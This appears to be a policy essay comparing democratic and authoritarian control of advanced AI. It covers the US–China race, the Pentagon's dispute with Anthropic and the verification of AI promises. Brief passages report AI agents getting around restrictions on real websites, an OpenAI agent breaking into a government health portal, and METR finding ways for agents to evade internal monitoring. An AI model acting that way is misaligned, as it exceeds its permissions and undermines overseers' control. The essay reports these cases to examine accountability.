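If AI could make a dictator impossible to remove, democracies have an obvious reason to build the most capable AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and could profit if governments agreed with him, though this doesn't show that his argument is wrong.

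### The case for a democratic lead

The first premise is that superintelligence would decide wars. Aschenbrenner's analogy is the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even let a country find and destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons. Amodei is less sure of that but does not want to rely on nuclear deterrence.

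Their second premise is that China could win. In 2024 Aschenbrenner pointed out that China could already make fairly advanced chips, had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the entire United States has, and could steal US research. Chinese models have since trailed the best US ones by about four to nine months, so he was right not to dismiss China.

Third, both men think an authoritarian government would make worse use of such AI than a democracy would. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he prefers a political system that can discover and correct its mistakes. His argument doesn't rely on Western values being correct.

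The fourth premise is that a lead gives developers time for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks they may need to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control their AI. A country with a two-year lead could do that and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead could not. Amodei adds that each generation of AI helps to build the next, so an early lead could keep growing.

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between equal rivals is unworkable because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that Amodei's 2024 essay proposed a coalition of democracies with "robust military superiority" that would share AI's benefits with countries supporting its strategy. In 2026 Amodei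 called for a complete ban on selling China chips, chip-making tools or data centres.

### What racing does to safety

An AI that nobody controls is equally dangerous no matter who built it. In *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that the machines would win a race between the United States and China. He also distrusts companies that promise to solve the control problem in time, because sellers of tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol played down the risks of their products too.

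The disagreement depends on how much a race increases the risk of losing control of AI, and on how bad authoritarian control of AI would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a democracy has a 90% chance of finishing first if it races and a 60% chance if it is cautious. Whoever finishes first has a 30% chance of losing control of the AI if the democracy races, and a 10% chance if it is cautious. If democratic control is worth 1, loss of control 0, and authoritarian control *a*, then racing is worth 0.7(0.9 + 0.1*a*) and caution is worth 0.9(0.6 + 0.4*a*), so racing is better only if *a* is below about 0.31.

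| Chance of losing control in a race | Racing is better if authoritarian control is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 20% | 64% of democratic control |
| 30% | 31% of democratic control |
| 40% | Nothing, meaning that it is even worse than losing control |

Two people who agree about China can disagree about whether to race it to build advanced AI because one is more optimistic about alignment. Someone who considers permanent totalitarian rule worse than human extinction might favor racing whatever the risk.

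Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be dangerous, which is why he wants a large lead. But the actual US lead is much closer to two months than to the two years he wants. Several competing companies also share that lead, so no single company can decide to use it for safety. In November 2026 Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

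Talk of an AI race may also help cause one. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner predicts more likely, because governments respond to such language with military measures. This is plausible, but China was investing heavily in AI long before Aschenbrenner wrote, and it would probably have continued even if US officials had said nothing about a race.

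Another objection is that repression at home does not prove that a state intends to conquer other countries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, first published in Current Affairs, notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from the party's AI. It also accuses the US president of invading one country and trying to starve another. Studies of war give the objection some support, finding that democracies very rarely fight each other but have often fought authoritarian states. A Chinese official therefore has reason to fear a US lead too.

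### Elected leaders and companies also want power and profit

Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying user of powerful AI, but he also worries about democracies, which he ranks second, and AI companies, including his own, which he ranks fourth. Democracies have rules to stop their armies and spies from turning on citizens, but those rules work partly because such an operation needs many people, and AI would reduce that number. He proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their authoritarian enemies. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

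Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems and found features that enable authoritarian practices under both democratic and authoritarian governments. In centralised systems, executive or security bodies often escaped formal oversight, while in fragmented ones, responsibility was spread so widely that nobody was accountable for the result. The six systems were not a random sample, so the study cannot show how common such abuses are under each kind of government.

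Companies have a different problem, because they can lose only what they own. Suppose an AI company worth $800 billion could reduce the risk of a $5 trillion disaster by one percentage point by delaying a model for three months, at a cost of $20 billion. The delay would be worth $50 billion to the world but only $8 billion to the company, so the company would release the model on schedule. An authoritarian ruler also ignores most of the harm to other people, but he expects to be in charge of the same country in ten years, while a company may expect a competitor to release a similar model within weeks, which gives it less reason to delay.

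### Famine, child mortality and pollution

Past famines offer some evidence about whether democracies protect their people better than authoritarian states do. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press. A free press warns the government about a famine, and elections give the government a reason to act. Under China's authoritarian government, officials reported record harvests during the famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed around 30 million people.

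Researchers dispute some borderline cases, such as Niger in 2005, and most famines have struck poor countries, few of which were democracies. But Sen's own comparison of India and China is a more serious warning. In 1989, he and Jean Drèze calculated that India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's ordinary death rate. Every eight years, these extra deaths from everyday hunger and disease outnumbered the deaths in China's famine. Indian democracy prevented famine but tolerated a larger number of deaths that did not make headlines.

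Democracies have lower child mortality on average, but they are also richer. Suppose child mortality is 10 per 1,000 in every rich country and 60 in every poor one, whatever the form of government. If 70% of democracies and 30% of authoritarian states are rich, the averages will be 25 and 45, even though democracy has no effect on mortality. Adjusting for wealth removes this error but can understate democracy's effect. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% over 25 years. If they are right, some of the wealth that researchers adjust for is a result of democracy.

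Michael Ross found in 2006 that many earlier studies had left out authoritarian states with good health records because those states published too little data. After correcting for this and other problems, he found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality. Masayuki Kudamatsu avoided much of the difficulty by comparing children born to the same mother before and after democratization in 28 African countries. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 12% of the average. John Gerring, Strom Thacker and Rodrigo Alfaro found only slight evidence that a country's current level of democracy matters, and much stronger evidence for the effect of its experience of democracy over the past century.

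Results for pollution are similarly mixed. In a study of 42 countries between 1971 and 1996, Thomas Bernauer and Vally Koubi found that more democratic countries had less sulphur dioxide in their cities. Yet China cut its fine-particle pollution by about 40% between 2013 and 2021, according to the University of Chicago's energy institute, while the air in democratic India remained roughly twice as dirty.

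These studies suggest that democracy helps most when a harm is sudden, visible and easy to blame on the government. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra similarly found that US voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after disasters but not for spending on preparation, although each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A loss of control over AI would certainly be visible, but voters may not reward the work that prevents it because they don't see that work.

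### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An authoritarian ruler wants AI that obeys him and suppliers that don't refuse him. The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 tests how differently an elected government behaves.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use an emergency law to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.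 The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* associates the supply-chain risk label with dangers such as spying and sabotage.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

The government argues that an army cannot depend on a supplier that decides what its product may be used for. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company can decline the government's business but cannot both supply an essential system and control its lawful uses. At a court hearing in May, two judges also raised the unpredictability of AI. One of them called the model "a fundamental black box",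 according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic says the government punished it for speaking out. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human supervision and that existing law did not anticipate what AI surveillance could do. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Two courts reached opposite conclusions under two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions in question. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to its models after delivery, but the government later conceded that Anthropic had no such access. The Pentagon also kept negotiating with Anthropic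 after calling it a danger, which Lin considered inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. It held that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). According to Stanciuc (2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*), the majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of the company's support for AI regulation. The dissenting judge said that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply-chain risk under the law (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals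 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree. The case may already be influencing other suppliers. CCIA, a technology industry group, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

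The government has a serious point. Nobody elected Amodei, and if accountability to voters is what makes a US lead desirable, a company should need a good reason to overrule elected officials. But allowing all lawful uses protects the public only as far as the law does. Amodei gives the example of recording conversations in public places, which is probably constitutional and was harmless when nobody could listen to all the recordings. The government also did not need to threaten Anthropic's other business, because it was free to choose another supplier and soon did.

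Beijing's treatment of Ant in 2020 began similarly, with a businessman contradicting officials and a sudden, costly punishment. But Ant did not challenge its punishment in court, whereas Anthropic sued, a judge examined the government's evidence in public, and the company continued its work and its criticism. US institutions gave Anthropic a realistic chance of reversing the retaliation that Lin found, although they did not prevent it.

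### Trump's position and the developers' disclosures

In speeches, at least, Xi sounds more cautious about AI than Trump does. Xi has called for laws and emergency plans to keep AI under human control. In September Trump called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He said in November that he did not mind guardrails, but later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His stated reason, which Chinese officials also give, is that the other country must not get ahead.

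US developers have nevertheless told the public far more about their failures than Chinese developers have. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude acted on real websites without permission. In most of them, Claude got around a restriction instead of stopping. A company that looked less carefully or disclosed less would appear safer, so these reports do not show that US models are more dangerous.

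The disclosures can also come late. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A ruler's local officials hide accidents to protect their careers, and a company has similar reasons to delay disclosure. Once the government knew, though, Australia's prime minister could complain in public. Foreign governments have rarely had that much information about a Chinese model.

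### Which checks have changed a developer's conduct

The clearest change followed an outside evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored the agents it used internally. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that METR found several ways for an agent to avoid notice. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It now monitors all of these runs for its most capable models. OpenAI might have made this change without the evaluation, but it addressed the gap METR had found.

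Both companies have since given evaluators more access. Anthropic lets six METR staff work almost like employees. It cannot veto their reports, though it can remove some details. OpenAI has similar agreements with four organisations but can ask them to delay publication. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them just when an evaluator found something expensive to fix.

Internal investigation also led Anthropic to change its practices. After Anthropic discovered what Claude had done on real websites, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It made this decision before the public could judge it.

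The effect of resignations and press reports is harder to establish. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public concern rose sharply. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon afterwards. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Two months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, but Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this. The publicity may have made the delay easier to justify to investors and staff, but nobody has shown that it caused the delay.

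Courts have so far restrained the government more than the developers. Lin's ruling protects a company's right to refuse government demands, which matters if the government next asks for AI that spies on voters. In November several non-profit organisations sued five AI companies to stop them from developing more advanced models, but no court has decided the case.

Elections and Congress have not yet changed what any developer does. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) says this makes strong AI laws much more likely, although it found that AI decided few votes. Three major proposals would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, but none is law, and Trump could veto any of them. Amodei recalls that it used to be hard to convince most policymakers that anything but a laissez-faire approach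 made sense.

State law has moved faster. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions.

### Who finds out, who speaks, who can stop a project and who pays

The table compares China with two versions of the United States because a government can move AI development out of public view. Democratic checks achieve little when a project is secret, as Hanford showed.

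| | China | US commercial developer | Secret US project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can learn of a danger | Staff, regulators, and anyone who tests an open-weight model | Staff, invited evaluators, customers and, for serious incidents, California officials | Cleared staff and a few officials and members of Congress |
| Who can publicise it | The company and some researchers, but journalists and insiders risk prison | The company, former staff, journalists and, within limits, evaluators | Almost nobody without breaking the law |
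| Who can stop the project | Party leaders, quickly and without a court | The company, and the government where it has legal authority | The president, or Congress by refusing money |
| Who pays if it goes wrong | The public, and officials whom the party chooses to punish | The public, investors, and politicians at the next election | The public, perhaps without knowing why |

The United States does much better on the first two points as long as companies do the work in the open. A researcher who resigns from Anthropic can give interviews the next day, while a Chinese engineer who did the same might be charged with leaking state secrets.

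Xi could halt every large training run in China within days, while a US president who tried to do the same would face lawsuits. China has not used this advantage. The US government can still act fast when it has the legal power. In June, an export-control order led Anthropic to shut off two models, although the government was trying to keep foreigners from using the models, not to make them safer.

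Neither country makes the people who take the risk bear most of the damage. A US company can go bankrupt and a president can lose office, but a catastrophe would harm the public far more than either penalty would harm those responsible. Penalties after the event are also useless if nobody is left in control to impose them.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to lock down its AI laboratories so that China cannot steal their work. Protecting a model's parameters from theft doesn't require hiding its faults from the public. But if the government also classified test results and accidents, evaluators could no longer publish and employees could no longer speak out. In trying to protect its lead, the country would lose much of what made a democratic lead worth having.

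## What would make an authoritarian state's promises about AI credible

Whichever country leads in AI, others will be close enough behind to cause a disaster, so governments have reason to exchange promises about AI. Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control, but foreign governments need a reason to believe him before they rely on that promise. A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe, either because breaking it would harm the government that made it or because others would find out if it were broken. US promises raise a similar question, since a new president can abandon them.

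### Why a ruler's promises are hard to believe

China's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but no Chinese court will enforce that guarantee against the Communist Party. People have little reason to believe the promises of a ruler who is above the law.

Being able to break promises can also hurt the ruler. If lenders accept 5% interest from a reliable borrower, they will want about 31% from a king who has a one-in-five chance of repaying nothing, because 1.05 ÷ 0.8 is about 1.31. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in 1989 that England solved this problem after 1688, when Parliament gained enough power to stop the king from breaking his word. The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government wanted so much money because it was at war with France, but lenders still had to be willing to provide it.

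Foreign governments also have more trouble detecting broken promises. A Chinese company knows at once when officials seize its property, but a foreign government may not learn for years that a secret laboratory is breaking a treaty.

### How authoritarian leaders can bind themselves

Some political scientists think authoritarian leaders can make credible promises without courts or elections. Carles Boix and Milan Svolik argue that a council or party committee lets a ruler's allies see whether he is keeping his bargains with them. The allies can threaten to remove him if he breaks those bargains, and they are less likely to rebel over a false rumour. Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer found more private investment in autocracies with well-organised ruling parties, which suggests that investors trust these regimes more.

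Jessica Weeks extended the argument to foreign policy. Party elites can punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, so a single-party regime's threats should be somewhat credible. She found that other states resisted such threats about as rarely as threats from democracies, and less often than threats from personal dictators. Public opinion can have a similar effect. Jessica Chen Weiss argues that when Beijing allowed anti-American protests in 1999, after US aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade, it showed that compromise would be politically risky at home.

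These arguments apply less well to a promise about AI. Elites and citizens can punish a ruler only for broken promises they know about, and they may not object when the promise was made to foreigners. Boix and Svolik's mechanism also depends on allies who can remove the ruler, and Xi's allies have become less able to do so.

China's record of keeping promises is mixed. In September 2015 Xi said publicly in Washington that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 US officials were reporting Chinese missiles there, which Beijing called defensive. On the same visit, after the United States had threatened sanctions, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen by about 90% in two years, though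 much of the fall came before the agreement. In 2018, with relations much worse, US officials accused China of breaking the agreement.

### The biological weapons ban and Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It prohibits countries from developing, making or stockpiling such weapons, but it did not set up an inspection body. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

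The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines but also worked on weapons. The cover was plausible because the same equipment can grow bacteria for either purpose. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

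On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not prove them. When Soviet doctors presented the meat story to US scientists in 1988, some found it plausible.

Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed how large the programme was. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples from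 the KGB. The government had kept up its denial for 13 years, and it took a defector and a change of regime to end it.

### The inspected missile treaty

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline in June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

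Each side first told the other how many missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors then visited the bases to count the missiles, watched crews burn, crush or blow them up, and could return at short notice. Inspectors also lived beside one factory in each country for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so US inspectors measured what left the factory and could scan it.

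Intrusive inspections worried both the US and Soviet governments. US officials had proposed a right to inspect almost any site. When Soviet negotiators became willing to accept this, the Americans asked for less because they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own weapons factories.

The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Inspectors had watched crews destroy the old missiles, but the treaty could not guarantee that nobody would build new ones.

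### Why the two records differed

Inspections made cheating on missiles much harder to hide, but the Soviet Union also had less reason to cheat on missiles than on biological weapons. It gained a lot from the missile treaty, which removed US missiles in West Germany that could reach its territory within minutes. It would have gained little by hiding a few of its own, since it had thousands of other nuclear weapons that could hit the same targets. The United States had already given up biological weapons, so a secret Soviet programme could give the Soviet Union weapons that its main rival lacked.

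A simple model combines these three differences. Let B be what a government gains from a working agreement, G the extra it gains from undetected cheating, and L its loss if others catch it, when it also loses B. If the chance of detection is d, it does better to keep its word when

B > (1 − d)(B + G) − dL, which simplifies to d > G/(B + G + L).

The numbers below are invented.

| Agreement | Benefit of the agreement (B) | Extra gain from cheating (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed |
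|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 2 | 10 | 8 | 50% |
| Missiles | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10% |

The missile treaty therefore included far more inspection, even though it needed less. For a promise to be credible, a state caught breaking it must also suffer a real loss. The Soviet Union faced few consequences in 1980 for the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, although the US government already suspected that the anthrax came from a biological weapons facility.

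A government that plans to cheat will probably reject inspectors, so some of the treaty's success must have come from Gorbachev's wish to reduce the number of missiles. An offer to accept inspections is therefore some evidence that a government plans to comply, because inspections are riskier for one that plans to cheat.

### Which AI promises would serve the regime

The same reasoning suggests that foreign governments should ask what China would gain by breaking a particular promise, rather than whether it keeps its promises in general.

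| Promise | Whether keeping it helps the regime | What it could gain by cheating | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a loss of control | Yes, though less if it fears falling behind | A more capable model sooner | Tests of models, inspectors in companies, monitoring of data centres |
| Keep humans in command of nuclear weapons | Yes | A surer response if an attack killed its leaders | Military exercises, physical procedures, talks between officers |
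| Limit surveillance | No | Better control of opponents | Police contracts, leaks, citizens' accounts |
| Share the benefits of AI | Abroad, often; at home, while it needs its people | Money and bargaining power | Asking the recipients what they received |

### Preventing a loss of control

A general promise to keep AI under control is almost useless, because outsiders might not learn that a government had broken it until after a disaster. Narrower promises are easier to check. For example, China could agree to let outside experts test its most capable models before their developers publish the parameters, or to report within three days whenever an AI agent escapes from a test environment.

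Common interests make such promises more believable. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Gabriel Wagner, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, sees more common ground between the Chinese government and Amodei than people might assume, even though Beijing rejected Amodei's call to slow down. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, warned in the same article that neither the US nor the Chinese government appeared ready for a real loss of control.

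In September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

A channel for warning other countries about AI incidents helps only if governments use it. Beijing would have good reason to warn Washington about a runaway agent spreading through foreign networks, because it might need help stopping the agent. It would have much less reason to mention an agent that had escaped and been caught inside a Chinese military laboratory. The same is true of Washington. Governments are therefore most likely to keep secret the incidents that would teach other developers the most.

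Chinese leaders would be more tempted to cheat if they thought the United States was about to build superintelligence. In the model, G would rise sharply and B might fall, so checks that were good enough in a calm year could fail when they mattered most.

### What monitoring of chips and data centres can reveal

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide. To finish a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 100 days, a developer needs about 145,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips use about 200 megawatts, as much as the homes in a fair-sized city. Satellite images can show the buildings, the cooling equipment and the power lines.

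A run 1% as large needs only about 1,450 chips and 2 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary industrial building. That is still a significant amount of computing power. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips in about two months.

Monitors can also check roughly where a chip is. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a signal within 4 milliseconds must be within 400 kilometres of the sender. In 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that uses this principle. But the method works only if the owner cooperates and the chip can prove its identity, and foreign monitors could use it on Huawei's chips only if Beijing agreed.

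Nobody outside China knows how many advanced chips it has. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024 alone. The upper end of that range would be enough for the large training run described above. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting work on superintelligence until developers can build it safely, treats finding and monitoring existing chips as a separate problem. It proposes introducing the agreement in stages, which would allow time to count the chips.

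Chinese companies can also train models outside China by renting computing power in overseas data centres, and inspectors who visited only Chinese sites would miss this work. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted these companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

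Inspectors could learn much more inside a data centre. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a copy of the model they are training. The developer would hand over its training records, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched the saved copies. A developer that had lied about its training would find it very hard to invent records that matched those copies.

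Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If a company secretly used 10% of its chips for forbidden training, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. If it used only 1%, the chance would fall to 26%, and inspectors would need to sample about 300 chips for a 95% chance of finding one.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show whether a model will accept correction. It also would not show whether a finished model is helping a hospital or a secret police force, because the chips do much the same arithmetic for both. A developer could also find a way to train equally capable models with less computing power, and a limit on the number of chips would then permit more dangerous models than its designers intended.

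No agreement yet lets the United States or China inspect the other's AI data centres. Each would fear that inspectors might steal its models or learn how many chips its army has. Inspections would also expose how China builds political loyalty into its models.

### Keeping humans in command of nuclear weapons

Authoritarian rulers rarely want to share the power to launch nuclear weapons with a general or an AI. Their main reason to break a promise to keep that power from AI would be fear that a surprise attack could kill the leadership before it gave an order. Soviet leaders had that fear in the 1980s. According to the journalist David Hoffman, they considered a fully automatic system for launching a retaliatory strike but rejected it. Instead, they built a system called Perimeter, which left the final decision to officers in a protected bunker.

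Outsiders could not verify the software in such a system, because engineers could change it as soon as the inspectors left. Physical arrangements are easier to check. If crews must fit a warhead to a missile by hand, software alone cannot launch a nuclear strike. China traditionally stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles, although US officials believe it now keeps more of them ready to fire.

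In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. No one can verify the promise, but it is fairly credible because breaking it would endanger the leader who made it.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on television that they had agreed on a wider rule. According to AsiaOne, he said that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

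The Chinese account was different. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua presented this as Xi's own view and did not mention military decisions. The article did report that the two sides had agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", so it did not leave out every agreement.

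Beijing may have accepted the rule but preferred not to publicise it, or Bessent may have described a general conversation as a firm commitment. Either way, when only one side has described a promise, the other can easily deny it.

Bessent's wording also left room for disagreement. He spoke of "any" military decision, then of "major" actions, and later of launching a major operation. A rule that only required a human to launch an operation would let AI choose every target after that. Human involvement can also be minimal, as when an officer approves 1,000 targets in an hour, spending an average of 3.6 seconds on each.

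*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The leaders also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Trump made his statement against global AI regulation at the same summit, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). Bessent may be right that competition need not affect the military agreement. But armies gain speed by removing people from decisions, so each side has more to gain from cheating on this rule than on the nuclear one. Neither side has offered a way to check that the other is complying.

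### Limiting surveillance

A promise to limit surveillance would require China's Communist Party to give up something that helps it find opponents. China's personal information law, in force since 2021, restricts what companies may collect but lets state bodies handle personal data to carry out their legal duties, so the police can continue surveillance without breaking it. China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 but has not ratified it.

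Monitoring chips would not help here because face recognition runs on modest computers. Researchers have learned a lot from police procurement notices, but the government could stop publishing them if they became evidence of a broken promise. Citizens who noticed the cameras still working would take a serious risk by telling foreigners. In the model, B is small, G is large and d is low, the same combination that made the biological weapons ban fail.

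Other countries have more influence over Chinese surveillance systems on their own territory. They can refuse to buy the systems, or insist on inspecting the software and keeping the data in the country.

### Sharing the benefits

Promises to share AI with other countries are easier to believe, because the recipients can see whether they get anything and because sharing brings China influence. China's state television reported that in July 2026 Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years for people from developing countries, along with cooperation centres set up with groups such as the African Union. The training places average 1,000 a year, a small number that China can afford.

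Benefits are also more credible when they come up front and can't be revoked. When a Chinese company publishes a model's parameters, it cannot take them back, so users don't have to trust its future behaviour. But if the model runs on Chinese computers, Beijing could cut off access during a dispute. Making benefits irrevocable can conflict with safety, however.

Chinese citizens would have to rely on a longer-term promise, and the party would have less reason to keep it once AI did most of the citizens' work. Giving people shares in AI companies today would be more convincing than promising them payments in 2040, but only if the state could not confiscate the shares.

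### What the World AI Cooperation Organization can require

China has created an international body that could, in principle, hold governments to promises like these. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China's National People's Congress Standing Committee ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify it and that 38 countries were now founding members.

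The duties of membership are light. Members must pay annual contributions and give at least a year's notice before leaving, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. A council of all the members decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it.

Magliveras describes the WAICO agreement in detail and mentions no power to inspect a laboratory, demand a company's test results or punish a member, though he thinks the organization might one day produce binding rules. It also deals only with civilian AI, so it could not check a promise about military decisions or nuclear weapons.

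SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's stated priorities as helping countries develop AI skills, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the United Nations. These do not include inspections. The 37 members it names include Russia, Iran, Brazil and Indonesia but not the United States. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own. They may come to depend on Chinese models and training, and would then be reluctant to vote for inspections that China opposed.

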